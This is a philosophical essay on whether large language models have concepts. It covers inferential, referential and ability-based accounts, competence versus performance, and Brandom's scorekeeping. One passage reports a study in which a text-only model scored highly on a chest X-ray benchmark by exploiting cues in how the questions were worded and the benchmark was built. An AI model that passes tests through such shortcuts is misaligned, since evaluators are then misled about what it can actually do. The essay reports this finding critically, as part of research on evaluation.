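# Whether language models have concepts: inferential, referential and ability-based criteria

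## What it means to say that a language model has a concept

Most philosophers and cognitive scientists use the term "concept" to mean a constituent of thought. Somebody who thinks that arthritis is painful combines the concepts ARTHRITIS and PAINFUL, and can use either of them again in other thoughts. Philosophers often write the names of concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words such as "arthritis". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently about arthritis, deception and harm, and researchers and users say that the models have these concepts. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about the models and partly on what it takes to have a concept, which philosophers were disputing long before such models existed. The answer matters in practice because AI developers use language models to grade and flag the output of other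 AI systems. A model that grades for deception is of little use if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany deception.

A chat model might answer questions about arthritis so well that a rheumatologist would find little to correct. It might list the common forms, explain how rheumatoid arthritis differs from osteoarthritis, and tell a user that an ache in the middle of the thigh is probably something else, since arthritis affects the joints. Yet the model has no joints, has never been in pain and has never examined a swollen knuckle. Its answers leave open whether it has the concept ARTHRITIS or is only very good at using the word.

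### Word, concept, conception and understanding

Handling a word means producing it where competent speakers would accept it. A traveller can do this with a memorised phrase in a language they do not speak. Having a concept with a given reference takes more than this. Reference is the relation between a concept and what it is about, and the extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of ARTHRITIS is the set of all cases of the disease, including those no doctor has noticed. Some philosophers use "content" for reference alone, so that two concepts have the same content exactly when they refer to the same thing.

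A conception consists of the beliefs and information that a thinker associates with a concept. A conception of arthritis, for example, might include typical symptoms, remembered cases and a rough causal story. Conceptions vary from person to person and change as people learn. A newly diagnosed patient and a rheumatologist have very different conceptions of arthritis, but they can still talk about the same disease, and the patient can learn from the doctor. If each new belief created a new concept, the doctor's answer would be about something other than what the patient had asked about. Two concepts can also refer to the same thing and still differ for the person who has them. Someone may know the terms "osteoarthritis" and "degenerative joint disease" without realising that they name the same condition, and may worry about having both.

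Understanding a sentence requires both the right concepts and some skill with context. If someone invited for a walk replies "My arthritis is playing up", they are declining, and a listener could have the concept ARTHRITIS and still miss that. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, report that language models work out many implied meanings of this kind, for instance that people who praise a colleague only for punctuality may not think very highly of that colleague. They add that researchers remain deeply divided over whether drawing such inferences amounts to understanding.

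Most people who know little about arthritis still know what pain is and have joints of their own. The chat model has a textbook's worth of medical information but no acquaintance with pain or joints. So its rich conception of arthritis does not settle whether it has a concept that refers to the disease, because a sceptic can reply that all the stored information concerns how people use a word. The patient's case suggests that a human being can think about the disease even with a thin and partly mistaken conception of it.

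### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) summarizes how the model processes them. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token, called an activation, which later layers use. A mechanism called attention adds information from other relevant tokens to each token's activation, so the word "joint" gets different activations in "a swollen joint" and "she rolled a joint". The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

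The numerical weights that govern these computations come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives very large amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Van Duijn and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where U is a text, uᵢ is its i-th token, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the weights. Suppose a training text reads "Arthritis is inflammation of the joints". A model that gives "joints" a probability of 0.1 at that point scores log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the adjustment raises the probability to 0.9, the score rises to about −0.1. Nothing in the formula mentions diseases, or truth.

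Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers turn it into a chat model, such as the one that answers questions about arthritis, by training it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of alternative responses. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, developers often add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

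### What the training objective leaves open

Millière and Buckner reject the argument that language models have no concepts because developers train them to predict the next token. The argument assumes that predicting tokens is all the models do, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They object that developers train the models further after pretraining, and that the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does.

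*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares the effect of later training on language models to the histories of two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and it became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but as far as anyone can tell, the makers never reworked the basic formula for that purpose, so it is still a water displacer. Chat models resemble Play-Doh because developers have modified them to answer questions and give advice. This resemblance does not extend to base models, which nobody has modified in this way.

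For base models, the argument has to rest on the other mistake. A training objective specifies which outputs score well but leaves open how a system produces them. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives advice on baking. Both predict tokens, so calling them token predictors cannot explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't help with whisking an egg. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, survey research on the inner workings of models and conclude that very different mechanisms, from memorised text to compact general procedures, serve the same objective within a single model. A model might complete the sentence about arthritis from a stock phrase or from an internal state that responds to the disease however it is described, and it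 would score the same on that sentence either way.

Direct evidence shows that a language model can look further ahead even though it produces one token at a time. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, while it wrote rhyming couplets. Candidate rhyme words were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or replaced it with another, the second line changed.

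Exposing the fallacy removes one argument against attributing concepts to models, but it does not provide an argument in favour. The training objective is still relevant. Millière and Buckner accept that a model's architecture, data and objective plausibly constrain what it can learn, and on some theories of reference the training history helps to determine what an internal state is about. Finding out whether a model has concepts therefore requires studying the trained model.

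### Criterion and evidence, competence and performance

Any such study needs to distinguish the criterion for having a concept, which states what having it consists in, from the evidence that a system meets that criterion. A positive blood test for rheumatoid factor is evidence of rheumatoid arthritis, but the disease does not consist in the test result, since some healthy people test positive and some patients test negative. The chat model's good answers are likewise evidence that it has the concept ARTHRITIS, but theories differ on whether giving such answers is also part of having it.

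Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, uses a thought experiment to show how easily people can claim more than their evidence supports. Two systems hold the same map of six places and use the same procedure for finding routes, so they give the same answer to every question about that map. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections between the same six places in a new environment. One system builds a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. Tests on the first map could not have revealed this difference. The thought experiment proves nothing about any actual model, but it bears on how people describe results. In Wu's view, someone who writes that a model "learned the concept" should say whether the model was given the rule for the category, worked it out from examples or retained it for later use. Even if the chat model answered every question about arthritis correctly,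 it might not be able to learn the concept of a newly discovered disease from a set of case notes.

Cognitive scientists also distinguish what a system does on one occasion (performance) from what it is able to do (competence). In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions do not presuppose human knowledge. For example, a student can pass an exam without competence by cheating, or fail despite being competent because they panic.

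Radiology provides an example of success without competence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison, all of which could process images, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It relied on cues in the wording of the questions and on regularities in how the benchmark was built. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from reference explanations written by people, although they described images it had never received. Larger models had a milder form of the problem. Across six benchmarks, four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. The small model was competent at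 exploiting the benchmark, but it could not read an X-ray. A model's exam score on arthritis deserves the same suspicion until someone has checked how well the model does without the information that the questions are supposed to require.

A less familiar possibility is that a model has a competence but fails to show it. In experiments that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank tested whether models track grammatical agreement, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better, and separately compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model could assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still answer wrongly when asked which was better. Processes inside a model can also cause failures. Small networks that had already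 formed a general procedure for a kind of addition kept giving wrong answers for a while because memorised answers interfered with the procedure.

Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers who study language models apply the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely in one direction, doubting the models' successes but taking their failures at face value. They propose applying it to failures too, since a model may have a capacity but fail a test because the task makes some extra demand. To keep defenders from explaining away every failure this way, they require that the extra demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Whether a demand is independent of a concept depends on the criterion for having that concept. If having ARTHRITIS includes being able to say why a case counts as arthritis, a request for reasons is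 part of the test. Otherwise, the request may cause a model that has the concept to fail.

When a person answers a few questions well, we can guess how they would do on others, because human abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk on the methods that scientists use with animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. If so, such guesses are much less reliable for a model, and testers have to check one by one the abilities they would take for granted in a person.

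### Three families of account

Philosophers' accounts of what having a concept consists in fall, for the most part, into three families.

- On inferential accounts, a thinker has ARTHRITIS by using it in the right inferences, such as the step from "she has arthritis" to "one of her joints is inflamed". For the chat model the issue is then whether its moves from one sentence to another amount to such inferences, and on stricter versions whether it is answerable for them.
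- On referential accounts, a thinker has ARTHRITIS by having a constituent of thought that refers to arthritis, even if many of the thinker's beliefs about the disease are false. The reference may come from a community of speakers, as the philosopher Tyler Burge argued with the case of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, or from a function that an internal state has acquired.
- On ability-based accounts, having ARTHRITIS is being able to do certain things, such as telling cases of it from other complaints. Many versions include Gareth Evans's generality constraint, on which a thinker who has the concept can combine it freely with the other concepts they have.

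The same model can have a concept according to one account and lack it according to another. If its answers followed all the right inferential paths while its internal states carried information only about words, it would satisfy some inferential accounts but no referential one. Beckmann and Queloz face this difficulty when they ask whether a state inside a model is comparable to a human concept. They consider whether the state responds to the many ways a thing can appear in text, whether it responds most strongly to that thing alone, whether it helps cause the model's output, and whether it can be wrong. Theories of concepts disagree about which of these a concept needs.

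### "Concept" as a theoretical term

The disagreement may be partly about how to use a word. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a reply to commentators on his book about human conceptual thought, Shea proposes treating "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined in many ways. A demanding definition would require everything he finds in human deliberation: varied stores of information, working memory, a shared workspace in which different mental systems build up one picture of a situation, and the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. A narrow definition might require only that a representation can combine with others for general purposes. Young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts in the narrow sense, but that alone would not give them the powers of inference that come with the demanding definition. Shea recommends saying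 which attributes one has in mind and what they explain.

If he is right, "Does the chat model have ARTHRITIS?" has no single answer until somebody picks a definition, but a good deal remains to argue about. Researchers who picked the narrow definition would still need experiments to find out whether the chat model can combine ARTHRITIS freely with its other concepts. They also could not assume that the model will recognise an unusual case or notice that its first answer was wrong, since those abilities may depend on attributes that the narrow definition leaves out. Reference is even harder to settle by choosing a definition, because although people can decide what to call a concept, it is much less clear that they can decide whether a state inside the model is about inflamed joints or about the word "arthritis".

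Shea also allows that one definition may turn out to be best, because the term "concept" may pick out a natural kind. He starts from instances, the freely recombinable elements of deliberate thought, so a theorist can be wrong about their properties without changing the subject. He thinks there is a deep difference between people and current chatbots however concepts are defined. When people think with concepts, they use special-purpose systems for perception, movement, space and feeling to simulate situations. He thinks chatbots do not yet think in this mixed way, though he allows that engineers might soon supply what is missing.

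## Concepts as roles in inference

A person who hears that a colleague has arthritis will probably conclude that the colleague's joints hurt, that typing may be difficult, and that nobody else in the office will catch it. On inferential accounts, inferences like these make ARTHRITIS the concept it is. The best-known such account is conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its content from its role in a thinker's mental life. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes it as extending the older idea that a word's meaning is its use. The theory adds the use of symbols inside a brain or a computer. It also covers possible use, meaning what a thought would have led to if the thinker had believed or perceived something else.

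Some of the motivation for treating concepts as roles in inference comes from physics. The equation f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Students cannot find a definition of "force" that avoids all the other terms of Newtonian mechanics. They learn the terms together by solving problems with them.

In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman (1987) claims that words get their meanings from the concepts and thoughts they are used to express. On this theory, thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up, and concepts get theirs from their role in a person's psychology, which includes relations to things in the world. Harman also holds that the basic use of symbols is calculation rather than communication. For example, someone adding a column of figures uses numerals to work out the total before using them to report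 it. For a chat model, this would make the computations that lead to an answer more important than the answer itself.

### How far the role reaches

Suppose a thinker has a mental sentence that means "If Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) describes part of what the "if" must do, all of it among the thinker's thoughts. The sentence tends to produce "Felix is an animal" when combined with "Felix is a cat", and "Felix is not a cat" when combined with "Felix is not an animal". When the thinker wonders whether Felix is an animal, the sentence also tends to make the thinker check whether Felix is a cat.

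Other parts of a role involve perception and action. Seeing a swollen knuckle may lead someone to think they have arthritis, and that thought may lead them to put down a heavy pan. Block calls a role "short-arm" if it stops at the sense organs and muscles, and "long-arm" if it extends to things in the world. Harman defends long-arm roles. Block prefers short-arm roles plus a second factor, reference, which needs its own theory. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are about the same man but have different short-arm roles, so someone can believe one and doubt the other.

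A model that learned only from text has trouble satisfying either version. Millière and Buckner point out that Block originally required concepts to mediate between sensory input and behaviour, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. A defender might reply that text is a kind of input and output, and that many current models also process images and operate software. The problem matters more for some concepts than others. In Harman's view, perception contributes a great deal to colour concepts and less to number concepts. The theory also should not require particular senses, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, could presumably mean what other people mean by "Water tastes great".

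### Peacocke's condition for conjunction

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke tried to say exactly what a thinker must do to have a given concept. He called such a statement a possession condition. His simplest example is conjunction, the concept that English speakers express with "and". As Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, explains it, the condition involves three forms of inference, in which C is the concept to identify:

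p, q, therefore p C q

p C q, therefore p

p C q, therefore q

The introduction step at the top builds a conjunction from its parts, and the two elimination steps recover the parts. Conjunction is the one concept C that a thinker has if and only if the thinker finds inferences of these forms primitively compelling, and does so because they have these forms. An inference is primitively compelling to a thinker who finds it compelling, has not derived it from other premises or principles, and can have the concept without treating the inference's correctness as answerable to anything else. Most people who infer "Her wrist is stiff" from "Her knee is swollen and her wrist is stiff" find the inference compelling in this way. They consult no rule, and if asked to justify the step, they would not know what to add.

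Peacocke also explains how the condition fixes what C contributes to the truth of a sentence. C stands for whichever function makes all three forms of inference preserve truth. The introduction step preserves truth only if p C q is true when p and q are both true. The elimination steps preserve truth only if p C q is false whenever either p or q is false. Together these requirements determine all four rows of the truth table for "and".

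It is harder to say what would make an inference compelling for a language model. Ludwig notes that Peacocke's definition mostly explains "primitively" and leaves "compelling" unexplained. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives a plainer condition, under which a mental symbol AND means conjunction if accepting both P and Q leads to accepting P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads to accepting each of them. Researchers who can say what it is for a model to accept a sentence could check this condition without deciding whether the model finds any inference compelling.

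### A condition for ARTHRITIS

A condition for ARTHRITIS in the same format might start from a dictionary definition, "inflammation of a joint":

x has an inflamed joint, therefore x has C

x has C, therefore x has an inflamed joint

The introduction step is wrong, because a sprained ankle is an inflamed joint but not arthritis. Adding "and no injury explains it" helps, but ruling out injuries requires other medical beliefs, so the inference is no longer primitive. For much of the twentieth century, many specialists would have rejected the elimination step, though it looks safer, because they regarded osteoarthritis as wear of the cartilage rather than inflammation. Burge's patient, who believed he had arthritis in his thigh, would not find the step compelling either.

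The specialists would accept a weaker elimination step, from "x has arthritis" to "x has something wrong with a joint". But the same conclusion follows from "x has a dislocated shoulder", so the step does not distinguish ARTHRITIS from other concepts. Block describes the same problem with CAT. If a theorist keeps only the inferences that seem true by definition, and drops those like the step from being a cat to probably being able to purr, the remaining inferences fit DOG equally well.

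Peacocke allows possession conditions to mention perception. His condition for RED includes being disposed, in certain circumstances, to judge that something is red on seeing it. Perception is little help in stating a condition for ARTHRITIS, because most people who have the concept cannot recognise arthritis by looking, and doctors often need X-rays or blood tests to diagnose it. ARTHRITIS seems to depend on a much larger and looser set of connections than AND does.

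### The argument that text is enough

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a model can learn connections of this looser kind from text. They are replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a model cannot learn meanings from text because it never encounters the things that words refer to.

Their first premise is that meaning lies in the relations between a thinker's internal states. People can think about perpetual motion machines, which could not exist. They also know what a postage stamp is, although a country could issue stamps made of clear glass or stamps that existed only online. All of these would be stamps because people would pay for them to have letters delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, nobody had to learn separately that a credit card could buy a stamp.

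Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, use fractions to show how relations can give meaning to symbols that have none on their own. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, so a programmer might store a/b as the pair (a, b) and define addition by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

Adding 1/2 and 1/3 then gives (1·3 + 1·2, 2·3), which is (5, 6), or five sixths. The 1 in (1, 2) is a numerator only because of what the program does with the pair. If the program instead added pairs item by item, (1, 2) and (1, 3) would give (2, 5), and the same pairs could stand for walks across a city, with (1, 2) meaning one block east and two north.

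Piantadosi and Hill next argue that text carries evidence of the relations between people's concepts, because people use those concepts when they write. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. Text reveals only part of what people think, but it may still be enough to recover these relations, since mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of just one dimension.

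The remaining premise is that a model can pick up these relations by learning to predict text. Piantadosi and Hill treat this as an empirical question, with promising but partial results so far. In one study they cite, a model trained only on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to which. In another, researchers aligned the word representations of two languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words corresponded. If all the premises are true, a model can acquire meanings from text alone, and Piantadosi and Hill conclude that existing models probably have some already.

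They think only an examination of how a model's internal states relate to one another can establish what it means by anything, so they do not rest this conclusion on fluent output alone. Yet much of their evidence is success at tasks such as answering questions and continuing stories. The geometrical evidence is also limited. If a model's activations for "arthritis" and "joint" lie close together, the two are related somehow, but distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which can be inferred from the other. People can infer a joint problem from arthritis, but not arthritis from a joint problem. Evidence of an inferential role would have to show which states lead to which.

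Piantadosi and Hill also accept that reference is part of the role of some concepts, and that perceiving and acting would probably give a model richer and more human meanings. They compare a text-only model to people who did not yet know that water is H₂O. Those people's concept WATER lacked some connections it has now but was not meaningless.

### Constitutive inferences and mere beliefs

Suppose Ann infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and Ben does not. They seem to share a concept but disagree about tigers. If Ben also refused to infer "animal", Ann might wonder what he meant by the word. Philosophers used to explain this difference by saying that "Tigers are animals" is analytic, or true by virtue of meaning, while "Tigers are dangerous" is synthetic, or true because of what tigers are like. W. V. Quine argued that the distinction is not scientifically respectable.

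In *Unpacking a dog*, Fodor argues that Peacocke's book gives no principled account of which abilities make up the concept DOG. Someone who has DOG can do many things that other people can't, such as infer "bath for dogs" from "dog bath". Even the inference from "dog" to "animal" could turn out to be bad. If scientists discovered that dogs were Martian robots (an example Fodor takes from Hilary Putnam), people could fully grasp DOG and reject that inference.

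Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that conceptual role semantics then has to count every inference, which leads to holism, the view that the meaning of each expression depends on its connections to all the others. A patient who learned that children can get arthritis would acquire a different concept of arthritis. A chat model would too if any further training changed one of its medical beliefs, and the change would spread to all its other concepts. Nobody could say that the model had been wrong about arthritis before the update and right afterwards.

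Block accepts that the theory may have to stop treating meanings as simply the same or different. Psychologists could instead ask how similar two concepts are along several dimensions, much as decision theorists replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Close similarity may be enough for people to communicate, learn from one another and change their minds.

This seems the right reply to the worry about updates, but it makes comparisons with people harder to interpret. To say how similar the model's ARTHRITIS is to a doctor's, a researcher has to match up the concepts that each connects to, and those may differ too. For example, the model's ARTHRITIS connects to its PAIN, which has never been linked to being in pain. A score of 80% similarity would mean little until the researcher specified which inferences it included and how each was weighted.

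Another option, which Block takes from Paul Horwich, is to count only the inferences that explain the rest of a thinker's use of a concept. Scientists would then have to discover where the boundary between concept and belief lies. They can examine the inside of a language model much more easily than the inside of a brain, so they may have a better chance of finding such a boundary in a model.

### Experts who reject the inference

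The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that someone can reject any supposedly constitutive inference and keep the concept. One of his characters, Peter, understands English well but won't assent to "Every vixen is a female fox". He thinks that a sentence beginning with "every" is true only if things of that kind exist, and he has convinced himself that there are no foxes. He is wrong about foxes, but learning more about what the words mean would not correct his mistake.

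The logician Vann McGee certainly understands "if", but he has rejected some instances of modus ponens, the step from "If p, then q" and p to q, whether or not he is right to do so. In his example, set before the American presidential election of 1980, the Republican Ronald Reagan led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter came second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. It was not reasonable to conclude that if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, because Carter was far ahead of Anderson.

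In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) answers Williamson using Peacocke's word "primitively". He imagines an expert, Vanna, who decides that the step from "A and B" to A fails in quantum mechanics. She may refuse to take the step and still find it compelling when she considers it on its own. Williamson objects that Vanna could gradually lose even the inclination to take it. Boghossian thinks it matters how she loses it. If "Mary ate the apple" still seems to her to follow from "Mary ate the apple and the pear", and only her theory holds her back, she has the concept. If she can no longer see why anyone would find the step attractive, he doubts that she means by "and" what other people mean.

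This defence is plausible for AND, but it doesn't carry over to ARTHRITIS. Specialists who thought of osteoarthritis as wear did not have to suppress an urge to infer inflammation, and nobody took them to be discussing some other disease. An inferentialist can still defend a weaker claim. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* points out that Williamson attacks the strict view that it is impossible to understand the sentence without assenting to it. Boghossian suggests that mastering a concept may require accepting some inferences from a cluster, but no particular one.

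For the same reason, one missing inference would not show that a chat model lacked ARTHRITIS, though a tester should still ask why it was missing. The specialists had a theory of osteoarthritis that they could defend. A model that denied the role of inflammation in one conversation and affirmed it in the next would lack that justification.

### Rules that yield no concept

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior attacked the idea that inferences are enough for a concept. He invented a connective, "tonk", with one introduction step and one elimination step:

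p, therefore p tonk q

p tonk q, therefore q

Anyone who accepts these rules can infer any sentence from any other in two steps. For example, they can go from "Arthritis affects the joints" to "Arthritis affects the joints tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from there to "The moon is made of cheese".

Peacocke requires a concept's inferences to preserve truth, so he can deny that there is a concept TONK. Suppose that p is true and q is false. The introduction step preserves truth only if "p tonk q" is true, and the elimination step only if it is false. No truth function can meet both conditions. In 1962 Nuel Belnap proposed a test that does not mention truth. New rules must not allow anyone to derive sentences in the old vocabulary that they could not derive before. The rules for "and" pass this test and the rules for "tonk" fail it.

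If Peacocke's answer is right, a concept needs more than an inferential role, because the role also has to fit some way for sentences to be true. Peacocke later moved further in this direction. According to a review of *Truly Understood* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he came to think that truth and reference help explain what having a concept is. A developer could train a model on thousands of arguments that use "tonk" exactly as Prior's rules allow. The model might then follow the rules flawlessly, and there would still be no concept for it to have. Even perfect agreement with a pattern of use in the training data is therefore not sufficient for having a concept.

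### Association and inference

Millière and Buckner raise the worry that the correlations a language model learns from predicting tokens may only simulate inferential roles, without the normative force of real inference. John Searle made a similar complaint about computers in 1980. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for arranging Chinese characters. He produces replies that make sense to Chinese speakers without understanding the characters himself. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that current models do more than simulate understanding, but concedes that no unambiguous criterion separates real understanding from behaviour that merely resembles it.

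Defenders of conceptual role semantics can answer that simulating some things amounts to doing them. A simulated calculator really adds, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Block describes a machine that converts "3 + 4" into the binary numerals 11 and 100, computes 111 and displays "7". If content is a matter of role, those numerals stand for numbers because of what the machine does with them. Block answers Searle similarly, arguing that the candidate for understanding Chinese is the whole system, of which the man is only one part.

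This answer works only if the system's internal states stand in the right relations. Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Its answers about arthritis could be faultless, but no state of the machine would play the role of ARTHRITIS. Millière and Buckner say that language models are not literally like this, because they can memorise only a limited amount and can produce text that was not in their training data. Language models might still answer some questions by association.

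Careful tests can distinguish inference from association in particular cases. Suppose a model reads that if Maria has arthritis then her joints are affected, and that her joints are not affected. The passage repeatedly uses words associated with arthritis, so association alone would favour the conclusion that she has it. The inferential roles of "if" and "not" require the conclusion that she does not. Success on many such cases, in unfamiliar wording, would be good evidence of inference. It would not settle whether the model is answerable for the steps it takes, and such answerability is central to Robert Brandom's version of inferentialism.

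### Mathematical concepts and the Riemann hypothesis

These objections are weaker for mathematical concepts. The definition of a prime number, a whole number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, settles which inferences are basic. Harman thinks that number concepts keep some connection to perception, since people count the things they see, but that inference matters more. A model that can't see or handle things is therefore at much less of a disadvantage with PRIME than with ARTHRITIS.

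Language models have also done remarkable things with mathematical concepts. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which for numbers s with a real part greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where the extended function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these points are closely tied to how the primes are distributed.

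Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and its rules for "and" include the introduction and elimination steps in Peacocke's condition. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

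The check establishes that every inference in the proof is valid. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis in the 167 years since Riemann stated it. It is very hard to see how a look-up table or loose verbal association could have produced it. If having a concept means using it in the right inferences, the proof is about as strong as evidence from output can be that Claude has the concepts used in it.

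But the checker examines only the finished proof, which contains no record of the invalid steps that somebody tried and discarded. A system with a shaky sense of what follows from what could in principle produce a perfect proof if the checker caught its mistakes and it kept trying. Peacocke's condition concerns the steps that a thinker finds compelling, and those might include many that the checker rejected. The checker also accepts valid proofs regardless of their length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

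Some of the credit also belongs to Alpöge, who guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In the Lean file, the library's definitions give the term for primes its role, regardless of what happens in Claude's activations. To learn whether some state of the model plays that role more generally, researchers would have to test whether Claude also uses that state when it explains primes in English or helps a child share 13 sweets equally.

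### What would satisfy the account

The concept ARTHRITIS has no axioms and no checker, so evidence that the chat model has the concept would have to come from a wide range of inferences. The model should infer joint trouble from arthritis without automatically inferring arthritis from joint trouble. It should reason correctly about negated and hypothetical statements that someone has arthritis, and about wording unlike anything in a textbook. It should also use the concept consistently across tasks, which researchers can measure.

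New information should change only the conclusions it bears on. If a user asks the model to suppose that a virus causes one form of arthritis, the model should revise what it says about preventing that form but keep its advice about worn knees the same. A model that had only memorised sentences would not revise its answers so selectively.

Piantadosi and Hill's version also requires evidence from inside the model. Some internal state, or group of related states, should take part in these inferences, and altering it should change the conclusions that depend on the concept of arthritis while leaving most others unchanged. Otherwise researchers would know that the model's answers fit the concept's role, but not whether anything inside the model plays that role.

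On the long-arm version, the same state should also connect the model to patients. An X-ray of a damaged joint should activate it, and the state should then influence what the model does, such as whether it orders a blood test. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, models kept most of their accuracy after the images were removed, which is a reason to check that the X-ray itself activates the state.

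## Inference as a practice governed by norms

A chat model might draw all the right conclusions about arthritis without being answerable for any of them. Conceptual role semantics does little to address this possibility, because it mainly concerns the inferences that thinkers are disposed to make. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, focuses on the inferences that people ought to make, whether or not they are inclined to. On his view, the norms for these inferences come from a social practice in which speakers give and ask for reasons. Having the concept ARTHRITIS means being able to take part in that practice when the subject is arthritis.

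### Commitment, entitlement and scorekeeping

Someone who asserts a claim undertakes a commitment to it. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains that this includes responsibility for justifying the claim. A speaker who has a good enough reason for the claim is also entitled to it. Someone who guesses the winner of an election and announces it as fact is committed to the claim but not entitled to it, even if the guess is right. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. Scorekeeping means tracking what each speaker is committed and entitled to as the conversation proceeds.

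Suppose Ann tells Omar that their neighbour Ravi has arthritis in his knee, because the knee is swollen and stiff. Omar now treats Ann as committed to that claim and to its consequence that something is wrong with one of Ravi's joints. He also treats her as entitled to the claim, since swelling and stiffness are some reason to suspect arthritis. Then he remembers that Ravi fell off a ladder on Saturday, and tells her. Ravi could have fallen and also have arthritis, but the fall explains the swelling just as well, so Ann needs a better reason. She might say that a rheumatologist diagnosed Ravi in March, or she might withdraw the claim. If she withdraws it, she should also drop whatever she based on it alone, such as her advice that Ravi see a specialist. If she does neither, Omar will still regard her as committed to the claim but no longer as entitled to it.

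If Omar had only said "I don't think so", Ann would have owed him much less of an answer, because a challenge is also a claim and the challenger may need to back it up. Omar's doubt would count for more if he were Ravi's doctor.

Omar has to track what Ann's claim commits her to separately from what it commits him to. If Ann believes that ginger cures arthritis, her claim commits her to thinking that ginger would help Ravi, but Omar can accept what she says about Ravi's knee without accepting that. For Brandom, understanding a remark mostly means working out what follows from it for the speaker and for oneself. This is his answer to the worry that people with different beliefs about arthritis can't share a concept of it. He lets all the inferences count towards a concept's content, and says that people communicate by moving between each other's perspectives, which does not require identical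 contents.

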